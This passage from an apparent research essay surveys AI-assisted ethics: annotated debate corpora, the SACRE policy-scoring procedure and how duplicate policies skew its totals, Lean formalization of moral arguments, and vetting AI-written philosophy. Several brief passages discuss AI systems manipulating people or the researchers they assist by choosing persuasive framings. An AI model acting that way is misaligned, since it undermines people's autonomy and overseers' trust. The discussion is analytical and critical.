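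Models can also suggest critical questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave passages from *The Moral Maze* and US2016 to two models from 2023. Only 28% of the models' 495 questions were relevant and able to weaken an argument in the passage. Many of the others were too general, brought in new topics or challenged claims the speaker hadn't made. That success rate is out of date, but about one in six of the good questions were requests for a definition, which Walton's lists for these schemes never include. For example, when a speaker on *The Moral Maze* said that a form of capitalism had failed to generate "sufficient surpluses", a model asked how to define and measure them. Someone could usefully ask Sam what counts as pushing a person into surgery, and whether a generous offer to someone poor is enough.

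### Good and bad arguments with the same labels

Suppose Ruth had argued that hospitals should pay kidney donors because newspapers would sell more copies. An annotator would label this argument the same way as her real one, as a premise supporting a conclusion through the scheme "argument from positive consequences". If the prediction about newspapers were true, the critical questions wouldn't distinguish the two arguments either. Her real argument is obviously much better, but the corpus doesn't record that judgement.

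*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) compares ratings on 15 aspects of quality for 304 arguments from web debates. Agreement between the ratings never exceeded 0.55, and for arguments from debate forums it reached only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. One annotator rated an argument very low for effectiveness, while another thought its irony made it highly effective.

Even a reliable rating of effectiveness would not measure whether an argument is good. Alshomary and colleagues built a system that writes arguments appealing to chosen moral foundations, then had three liberals and three conservatives rank the results. When an argument challenged the readers' views, versions with a moral appeal were generally more effective. The study is tiny, but it shows how an AI system could use labels for moral appeals to tell people whatever is most likely to move them. Carlsmith's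 worry about AIs that manipulate the researchers they assist applies here.

Annotated debates have better uses. The BBC's Test Your Argument, an online tool based on the abortion programme, had more than 10,000 visitors in its first year. It asks them to pick the statement that best supports a claim, and to put three statements in order to build a case for each side. The tool can mark their answers without taking a position on abortion, because the annotators have already recorded which statements support which. Amidei, Piwek and Stoyanchev's *QTMM2012c+* adds speakers' roles and positions to a set of *Moral Maze* debates, so researchers can also search for how witnesses respond when a panellist challenges them.

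For ethics, these corpora are probably most valuable for testing whether an AI system has understood what people on both sides are arguing. Broadcast debates test this well because they are full of interruptions, hints and loaded questions. They are less suitable as models of moral reasoning for AI to imitate. The first-rate examples that Carlsmith wants to collect would be better models, and annotators could label them in the same way, but somebody would first have to decide which examples are first-rate.

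## SACRE: a scoring procedure for moral policy choices

Annotated debates record what people argued, but somebody still has to decide what to do. *Doing Ethics with AI* (2026), by Ghose, Rasaee and the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, proposes a way to calculate that decision. Its central procedure, Structurally Analyzed Collective Reflective Equilibrium (SACRE), collects possible policies for a moral problem, scores how well they agree with one another, and selects the policy with the highest total score.

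### Adjusting principles and judgments

The philosopher John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in 1971. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. You start with considered judgments, the ones you make when you are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. Then you look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one or the other, and continue until they agree.

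Suppose a rescue boat has time to reach only one of two lifeboats, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. You judge that it should go to the five, which suggests the principle "save the greatest number". But the same principle tells a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. That seems clearly wrong, so you add "without killing anyone". Now the principle forbids pulling the lever in the trolley problem, which you had thought was permissible. You can change the principle again, or decide that you were wrong about the lever.

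A narrow equilibrium only makes the judgments you began with more consistent. To reach a wide one, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology. Nobody can consider everything, and *Digitising reflective equilibrium* (2023) finds little evidence that philosophers ever carry out the method thoroughly.

Rawls had one person's thinking in mind, but a hospital's policy affects many people. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, therefore adds public values, which researchers can collect through surveys or citizens' juries. In one survey about the lifeboats, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five, and the other two tossed a coin. Utilitarianism supports the majority's choice. So does a simple form of contractualism, on which the right policy is the one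 you would choose if you didn't know which of the six people you were. Saving the larger group gives you a 5/6 chance of living, while a coin toss gives you 1/2. Savulescu concludes that saving the greatest number is highly plausible, but admits that it isn't clear how to decide which to revise when a theory and an intuition conflict.

### The five steps

SACRE turns the collective version into a calculation:

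1. Describe the scenario that needs a policy.
2. Collect candidate policies from the public, from experts and from ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism.
3. Score how far each public policy converges with each expert policy, and rank them by their totals.
4. Score those policies against the ones from the frameworks, and rank all the candidates again.
5. Select the policy with the highest total over both rounds.

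The published steps don't include dropping any candidates after the first round. If all candidates advance, the first ranking has no effect on the result, and one round of scoring would be enough.

SACRE also compares finished policies without revising them. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes a process in which theories and commitments change in response to each other until they fit. Leaving the policies unchanged avoids Savulescu's problem of which side to change, but it also removes the adjustment that gave the method its name.

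The scores come from QCCS, which extends an earlier 0–100 scale for how strongly a text expresses a concept. A language model presumably does the scoring, as it did in an earlier project that Ghose, Rasaee and Singer worked on. The paper from that project, *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse and colleagues, 2024), put 24 types of question about 17 animals to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and asked for answers from eight perspectives. GPT-4 then rated each answer for truthfulness and for consideration of the animal's own point of view. When asked whether it is okay to experiment on dogs, GPT-4 replied that the issue was complex and opinions varied, and it later rated this answer 85 for truthfulness and 50 for consideration. Answers from the perspective of public opinion averaged 92 for consideration of dogs, 57 for chickens and 23 for shrimp.

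That order is believable, but the paper states that nobody had validated the system. GPT-4 also marked its own answers. *MedConstBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in language models, warns that a single AI judge tends to favour its own output, so it uses several models calibrated against human ratings.

### Four ventilator policies

To see how the totals work, suppose a hospital has too few ventilators for the patients who need them. The policies below are realistic, but the scores are invented.

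- **Best chance**, from the public: treat the patients whose chance of survival a ventilator would raise most.
- **First come**, from the experts: treat patients in the order they arrive.
- **Healthy years**, from utilitarianism: treat the patients who would gain the most years of healthy life.
- **Lottery**, from egalitarianism: draw names.

First come and Lottery score fairly high together, at 70, because both ignore how much a patient would benefit. Savulescu describes first come, first served as a kind of lottery decided by time. The table has no score for the two frameworks against each other, on the assumption that SACRE scores only pairs of policies from different sources.

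| | Best chance | First come | Healthy years | Lottery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance | | 35 | 80 | 30 | 145 |
| First come | 35 | | 25 | 70 | 130 |
| Healthy years | 80 | 25 | | | 105 |
| Lottery | 30 | 70 | | | 100 |

In the first round, Best chance and First come each score 35 against the other, so they tie. In the second, Best chance gains 80 + 30 and First come gains 25 + 70. Over both rounds, Best chance wins by 145 to 130.

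### The same policy twice

Suppose someone rereads the public's suggestions and adds a fifth policy, Order of registration, under which the hospital treats patients in the order it registers them. This is almost the same as First come, so the two score 95 together. It also gets the same scores as First come against the frameworks.

| Policy | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance | 145 | 145 |
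| First come | 130 | 225 |
| Healthy years | 105 | 130 |
| Lottery | 100 | 170 |
| Order of registration | | 190 |

First come now wins easily, though nobody has offered a new reason for it or changed any of the original scores.

Ghose and colleagues don't make clear whether policies from the same source are also scored against each other. If they are, the duplicate still changes the result, with the two queues tied at 225 and Best chance at 180. If they aren't, the effect depends on who proposes the duplicate. If the experts propose it, First come gains nothing, because the two queues aren't scored against each other. Best chance stays ahead with 180, but Lottery rises to 170. A third version of the queue from the experts would then make Lottery the winner, by 240 to 215.

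Using averages doesn't help, because Healthy years would win the original contest with an average of 52.5, but Order of registration would win with 63.3 if somebody added it. It would be better to merge near-duplicates before scoring, as Kialo's moderators try to do with claims, but someone has to decide how similar two policies must be to count as duplicates. A cutoff of 75 would merge Best chance with Healthy years, even though Best chance would favor an 85-year-old who is very likely to recover over a 30-year-old who is slightly less likely to, and Healthy years could favor the 30-year-old.

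Vague policies also have an advantage. Suppose the public's fifth suggestion had been "Use the ventilators fairly and do as much good as possible", and it scored 70 against each policy from the experts and frameworks. It would win with 210, ahead of First come with 200, but the doctors would still not know whom to treat.

### When agreement is evidence

Duplicates are a problem because agreement is good evidence only if it comes from independent sources. Two witnesses to an accident are more convincing if they haven't discussed it with each other. In Savulescu's lifeboat case, someone who might be any of the six people, and who only wants to survive, will choose whichever policy saves the most of them. This form of contractualism therefore had to agree with utilitarianism about the case, so their agreement adds little support. To prevent a similar kind of double counting, Norman Daniels,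 who developed Rawls's method, proposed a rule that the background theories supporting a principle must not rest on the same judgments as the principle itself.

Even independent sources can agree on something false. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that people's confidence in their moral beliefs doesn't make those beliefs credible, so a coherent set of them may be only a coherent fiction. Singer made a related criticism in 2005. He argued that we recoil from pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but not from pulling a lever, because our ancestors evolved around the first kind of violence and not the second. He thought this difference had no moral significance.

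Savulescu reports that people in the ventilator surveys preferred to save patients without disabilities. A utilitarian framework that includes quality of life could give the same answer, which would count as convergence under SACRE. Yet Savulescu sees a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed patients equal consideration. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, an earlier paper on driverless cars, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argued that public preferences should not set policy directly. They looked for a principled way to use some preferences and disregard others. SACRE's five steps do not include a way to decide which preferences to disregard.

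Queloz (2025) argues that if the truth about what we ought to do isn't systematic, AI can't rely on coherence to find it, and people have to do more of the deliberating themselves. For example, equality and the number of lives saved may both matter, with no formula that settles every conflict between them. We would then have no special reason to think that the policy that best fits the others is right.

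The best reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops from T. M. Scanlon's work, is that the process of reflection justifies a view, and coherence is only the result of that process. Someone who has considered the rival principles, learned what explains their own judgments and corrected some of those judgments has more reason for their view than someone who hasn't. Removing the bad judgments in advance would also be a mistake, because it requires moral criteria that are themselves in dispute.

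This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium, though it doesn't guarantee truth. It supports SACRE much less, because SACRE scores the candidates without that process. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that to reach an equilibrium, people have to discuss counterexamples and examine their concepts as well as remove conflicts. For example, a convergence score of 30 between Best chance and Lottery doesn't take into account the case of a patient whom the lottery picks but the ventilator can't save.

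People could still use the scores as a starting point. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to trace where they diverged and ask who made the better choice there. A hospital committee could use a low score to find such a disagreement. The committee might then write a compromise, such as Best chance with a lottery for patients whose chances are about equal, and run the procedure again. In the surveys, people became more willing to toss a coin when patients' prospects were very close.

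SACRE does have one advantage over wide reflective equilibrium, the method it comes from, because it is definite enough to fail a test, as it did with the second queue. Singer once called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", because its defenders can absorb any criticism as one more thing to reflect on. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, also tries to make the method precise, by presenting a formal model of it.

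### Records, training data and Bioethics Bench

Ghose and colleagues also plan to share material that others could build on. Their software, Alethic-ISM, saves a version of every step and records how it was produced. If a hospital published such a record, a critic could find the duplicate queue, remove it and recalculate the totals. *Digitising reflective equilibrium* had already called for philosophers to publish their attempts at the method as reproducible data. The records would be useful even to people who reject SACRE's way of choosing the winner.

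A second plan, SACRE-FT, would train AI models on the procedure's outputs, then use those models in the procedure to produce more outputs. AlphaProof also learned from its own attempts, but Lean rejected the invalid proofs first. SACRE has no comparable check. If the scoring model overrates vague policies, for instance, the next model could learn to do the same.

The plan closest to a shared library is Bioethics Bench, a corpus for testing and improving such calculations in clinical, research and public health ethics. In June 2026 the project's website listed it as "In Development" and did not yet name a journal for the paper. By early December there was no sign of a released corpus or a later version of the proposal.

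Related work is better funded. In June, Bauer (2026) advertised a research job in quantitative methods at CREST-SG, a national programme in Singapore on collective reflective equilibrium, which Savulescu leads with Sumytra Menon. The programme covers healthy longevity, precision medicine, pandemics and AI. Its surveys could eventually supply the public preferences that SACRE needs.

There seems to be no published validation study of SACRE. Researchers could do a first study without settling which policies are right. They could score the same pairs repeatedly, with different models and reworded policies, and see whether the winner stays the same. They could also have people rate the pairs, measure how well the raters agree, as researchers do with annotators of debate corpora, and compare their ratings with the software's. They could add a near-duplicate to each set of policies in only a few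 more minutes.

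## What the cases share and where they differ

If a hospital published its SACRE scores, anyone could add them up again and confirm which policy won, but not that 35 was the right score for a particular pair of policies. A Lean proof can be checked much more thoroughly. According to Sutherland's log of the tests on the Riemann proof, one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

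Six features helped Mathlib, including a check that anyone can run. The table compares Mathlib with the ethics projects on all six.

| Project | Check anyone can run | Common definitions | Vetted statements | Results import one another | Maintainers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | every proof step | yes | yes | yes | 28 | mathematicians, AI systems |
| Gewirth and Kant in Isabelle | every proof step | the logic only | serious errors remain | the logic only | the authors | cited, not reused |
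| Utility theorems in Lean | every proof step | Mathlib's only | mixed | from Mathlib only | none shared | none known |
| phiLean (January 2026) | every proof step | planned | no stated standards | from Mathlib | none listed | none known |
| Horn's posters | none | no | by the project team | no | none now | students, scholars |
| Kialo | none | no | by moderators | claims, within a discussion | moderators | debaters, school classes |
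| *Moral Maze* corpora | agreement between annotators | shared labels | by annotators | shared data | research groups | researchers, visitors to a BBC tool |
| SACRE | the totals only | no | no | planned | the authors | none known |

A formal ontology could provide good common definitions, and a reasoner can check it for contradictions, but the other features depend on who builds it.

None of the ethics projects has both a kernel and more than a few users. Users matter because they find mistakes that a kernel can't. According to *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, people who formalize mathematics often choose a definition by trying to prove standard theorems with each candidate and dropping the unwieldy ones. Hardly anyone has used the formal versions of Gewirth and Kant in this way. Anyone who had applied Singh's axiom to eating when hungry would soon have found that it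 prohibits eating.

It is hard to attract users to a small library. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the main reason to choose Lean is the large body of mathematics already in Mathlib. Philosophers have no similar reason to choose phiLean, because its library is small.

Ethics may not need a kernel as much as mathematics does. In *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library*, Farmer proposes an alternative kind of library that puts communication ahead of certification. Contributors would still write in a formal logic, but they wouldn't have to prove every detail and check it by machine. Alonso lists a related project, the Annals Challenge, which states theorems from a leading mathematics journal without proving them. Philosophers could likewise write precise statements of moral theories and leave the proofs for later.

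Formalizing statements without proofs would leave less evidence that the statements are right. Buzzard's best reason to trust the AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups was that somebody had proved it. A proof is also more useful when people doubt the argument, as Gewirth's critics do.

### Disputed premises

Ruth and Sam, who argued about paying kidney donors, could both reason perfectly and still disagree. Suppose Ruth has four premises:

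1. Paying donors saves lives.
2. Hospitals ought to adopt any policy that saves lives and wrongs nobody.
3. A policy wrongs someone only if it leaves someone worse off.
4. Paying donors leaves nobody worse off.

She concludes that hospitals ought to pay donors. Sam has two premises of his own:

5. A policy that exploits people's need wrongs them.
6. Paying donors exploits people's need.

Lean can confirm that Ruth's conclusion follows from her premises and that premises 3 to 6 can't all be true, but it can't determine which of them is false. If most moral disagreement is like this, a proof assistant seems to check the part of the argument that nobody disputes. Bentham's Bulldog similarly worries that careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another, so an AI that began with the wrong moral intuitions could remain wrong.

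One reply is that a library needn't assert any of these premises. It can record what follows from them:

```
variable {Policy : Type} (pay : Policy)
  (SavesLives Wrongs Worsens Ought : Policy → Prop)

theorem pay_donors
    (p1 : SavesLives pay)
    (p2 : ∀ x, SavesLives x → ¬ Wrongs x → Ought x)
    (p3 : ∀ x, Wrongs x → Worsens x)
    (p4 : ¬ Worsens pay) :
    Ought pay :=
  p2 pay p1 (fun wrong => p4 (p3 pay wrong))
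```

The last line is the proof. By premise 3, if paying donors wronged someone, it would leave someone worse off. By premise 4, it leaves nobody worse off, so it wrongs nobody and premise 2 applies. Sam can accept this theorem without changing his mind about kidneys. Much of Mathlib works the same way. For example, its theorem about cancellation holds for any group but doesn't establish that any particular thing is a group.

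A second theorem would show that premises 3 to 6 cannot all be true, and this one helps locate the disagreement. If Sam grants that donors end up better off, he accepts premise 4 as well as his own two, so he has to reject premise 3. He and Ruth then disagree about whether an offer can wrong someone who is better off for accepting it.

Or Sam could reject premise 4. Once people can sell a kidney, a creditor might press a debtor to do so, which could leave the debtor worse off than if selling were impossible. Researchers could look for evidence of this wherever such a scheme exists.

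In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) writes that AI could do this kind of work on a large scale by formalizing published theories and searching for counterexamples. He expects the most from fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. In fields without definite answers, he thinks AI could still map the possible positions in far more detail than people can. But he notes that there is no well-documented case yet of AI solving a philosophical problem.

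Pensatura, a prototype by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, already combines several of the necessary parts. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes the system as storing each argument's premises along with a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Objections can be made to that claim too, like the undercuts on an argument map. Pensatura uses Lean to check the arguments that have a formal version, and it keeps everything so that it can be used or challenged in later inquiries. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

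A library like this would still need maintainers with the judgement to decide which premises are interesting enough to include. An AI system could produce millions of valid conditional results that are nearly as useless as "If hospitals ought to pay donors, then hospitals ought to pay donors."

### Choosing between the premises

Suppose Maya runs the hospital and has to decide whether to pay donors. She finds all six premises plausible. The library could help her most by showing what else a premise implies. For example, suppose a driver finds a man dying of thirst in the desert and sells him a bottle of water for his life savings. The man is better off than he would have been without the offer, so by premise 3, the driver hasn't wronged him. Maya might think this is obviously false and reject premise 3. Ruth might accept the conclusion and say that the driver did something bad without wronging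 anyone. Both could find the case in the library, but they would have to decide for themselves how to respond to it.

Maya may also be able to avoid the choice. If a hospital repays donors only for lost wages, Ruth and Sam might agree that this saves lives, leaves nobody worse off and exploits nobody. If Sam also agrees that the policy couldn't wrong anyone in any other way, premise 2 commits them both to the policy.

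The contradiction limits how confident Maya can be in premises 3 to 6. At least one of them is false, so the expected number of true ones, which is the sum of their probabilities, is at most 3. If she is 90% sure of each, the sum is 3.6, and she has to lower her probabilities by at least 0.6 in total. She could take all of it from one premise or spread it over the four.

A valid argument also sets a minimum for how sure someone should be of its conclusion, given how sure they are of its premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each of Ruth's four premises has at most a 40% chance of being wrong about at least one of them, and so should be at least 60% sure of her conclusion. Clay reports that Pensatura also includes tools for working with probabilities. But neither calculation shows how Maya should have arrived at her 90%.

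So the library would help people like Maya a good deal if they hadn't noticed what their premises imply. It would often help experienced moral philosophers very little, because they have already noticed. Utilitarians, for example, know about the case of the surgeon who kills one visitor to save five patients, and those who remain utilitarians have decided what to say about it.

### Definitions that take sides

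A library can favour one moral outlook before anyone adds a premise. Suppose that Ann and Bob have each made a promise, and there are two possible outcomes. In world 1, Ann keeps hers and Bob breaks his. In world 2, Bob keeps his and Ann breaks hers. Many people would say that Ann ought to bring about world 1 if she is the one choosing, and that Bob ought to bring about world 2 if he is. A library could define "better" in either of these forms:

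```
better : World → World → Prop
better : Person → World → World → Prop
```

The first definition uses one ranking of worlds for everyone. If we add the rule that people ought to bring about the better world, world 1 has to be both better and worse than world 2. An ordinary view about promises would then be contradictory in the library, although the problem comes from the definition.

The second form gives each person a ranking, so Ann's can put world 1 first and Bob's world 2. Utilitarians can use this form too by adding the premise that everyone has the same ranking. Mathlib's preference for general definitions therefore works well here.

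A single general definition doesn't always work. The temporal and counterfactual definitions of harm give opposite answers on whether the doctor who slows a patient's decline harms the patient, so no general definition can agree with both. Asher's plan to define each concept once would mean choosing one over the other.

Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for AI systems that have to apply human concepts to new cases. He thinks that different ways of extending our moral practices could give different answers about whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, and that there may be no objectively correct answer. He compares asking "whose version of philosophy?" with asking whom an AI system should be aligned to.

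The best answer is to keep rival definitions in the library and specify in each theorem which one it uses, but fewer results can then be shared. If a theorem about medical treatment involves harm, consent and obligation, and the library has three definitions of harm and two each of consent and obligation, the theorem has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions, and a proof of one doesn't automatically prove the others.

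Links between definitions can recover some of the loss. For example, anyone who is worse off overall is also worse off in some respect, so a rule against harming people in any respect also forbids harming them overall. This link works in only one direction, as the skinned-knee case showed.

Even a library with many definitions depends on the assumption that definitions are a good way to do ethics. Moral particularists, who doubt that general principles can capture what matters morally, could add cases to the library but would object to most of the theorems.

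### Waiting for faster AI

Large formalizations used to take years. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists five years for the four colour theorem, six for the odd order theorem and eleven for the Kepler conjecture. Then Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, two years into Buzzard's five-year project to do the same. A philosopher considering a five-year project to formalize Kant in Lean could reasonably decide to wait.

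Part of this argument carries over to ethics. An AI system could probably produce a Lean version of Gewirth's argument in a day, and a better one next year. But Claude was following a detailed exposition of a proof that number theorists already accepted. Gewirth's text leaves gaps, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to choose premises to fill them. A faster system would also have to choose premises, and someone would have to judge whether the result was still Gewirth's argument.

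Even in mathematics, Buzzard still has work to do after Claude's quick result. He writes on Xena that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from it, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He had also promised to add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he is still doing both. Claude also imported Mathlib, which would not have existed if everyone had waited for AI.

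The Riemann hypothesis provides the best argument for preparing early. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its proof within a day, partly because experts had already vetted the statement.

The experts could agree on one statement because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is. In ethics, each side would have to check the definition of its own view. Zhou could confirm that the library's version of the temporal definition is the one Zhou defends, and Immerman could do the same for the comparison with doing nothing. These checks depend on particular people, and faster AI won't give them more time. Gewirth died in 2004, so nobody can ask him whether he accepted the premise about goodness. For authors like him, a library could use permanent tags to link every Lean declaration to the original text, as Axiom's version of the Stacks Project does, so that readers could compare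 the two.

Knowing what to prepare is also harder in ethics. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so its statement was an obvious thing to formalize. Carlsmith expects AI to make the world very different, and a definition of harm or honesty that philosophers vet today might not fit the cases that arise then. This is a reason to wait, or at least to vet only the definitions people are likely to need soon.

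Manipulation is one of those. Carlsmith points out that an advanced AI system may be unable to settle a doubtful case by asking people. It might be able to predict that they will say yes to one description of the case and no to another, so choosing a description could itself be manipulative. Philosophers could collect cases and judgements about manipulation now, before they have to rely on such systems to describe the cases.

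### Checking AI-written philosophy

Waiting for AI makes sense only if people will be able to tell whether its philosophy is good. This is already a practical problem. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though he notes the figure depends on the detection software and how many false alarms it allows. Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) reports that AI has also written referee reports and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals.

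At least one journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, has knowingly published such work, an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some of Claude's errors. An expert had therefore examined the article closely before any referee saw it, which won't be true of most papers in a flood of submissions.

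Readers of philosophy can't check everything themselves, so they rely on signs of quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an article in a journal such as *Ethics* deserves attention partly because several experts judged it worthy. Readers also have reason to take an argument seriously when a respected colleague has chosen its words carefully, and less reason when the colleague only approved what a language model wrote. Nobody needed such signs for the Riemann proof, because the kernels would have rejected a bad proof from anyone. If a moral argument were formalized, readers wouldn't have to trust its author about validity, but they would still need some reason to spend time on the premises.

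AI can already help with the more limited task of checking whether a paper describes its sources correctly. *Skill Issue* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that philosophers should routinely use AI for this. An AI audit of Skorburg's own essay found that the essay's interpretation of one cited paper was undermined by controls the researchers had since added. Skorburg also reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt ran twenty of his published papers through an AI reviewer, and that 272 of its 278 comments identified genuine problems. A similar reviewer could probably catch a moral argument that uses "harm" in two senses. But a paper can describe every source correctly and still start from a false premise.

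Bentham's Bulldog discusses two plans for checking the rest. The first is a ladder in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, developers use the grades to train better systems, and those systems grade the next generation, and so on. It relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. The graders are supposed to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, so the ladder could produce an excellent Kantian and an excellent utilitarian with no way to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this but thinks that enough skill in philosophy may reveal some moral truths, as enough skill in biology reveals that evolution is true.

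The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several systems that reason differently, find out which does best on questions with known answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then trust that system on moral questions. This would remove systems that reason carelessly. But if two systems made identical forecasts and differed only in whether they think animal suffering matters, developers could not use the forecasts to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting morality right may require the right intuitions to begin with.

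Others doubt that AI can help with such questions at all. Dan Kaufman, quoted in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), criticises colleagues who have embraced AI and argues that value, obligation and virtue presume human feelings and perceptions that it lacks. Bentham's Bulldog replies that systems trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that current models already classify pointless, intense pain as bad. This reply is fair for familiar cases but weaker for unfamiliar ones, where people have written little for a model to learn from.

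The ladder also needs graders with steady standards. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars by Yibo Meng and colleagues. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their criteria so that AI would still fall short, or they may have learned that formal skill matters less than they had assumed. Sixteen people are too few to generalise from, but a developer who trained a system on grades from the first year might find that the same graders wanted something else by the third.

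The *AI Philosophy Competition*, now under way, is a larger test of expert judgement. The organisers invited essays written mainly by AI, each with an account of how the entrant produced it. At least twelve philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will judge them, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. If they also publish each judge's scores, other researchers could measure how much the judges agree.
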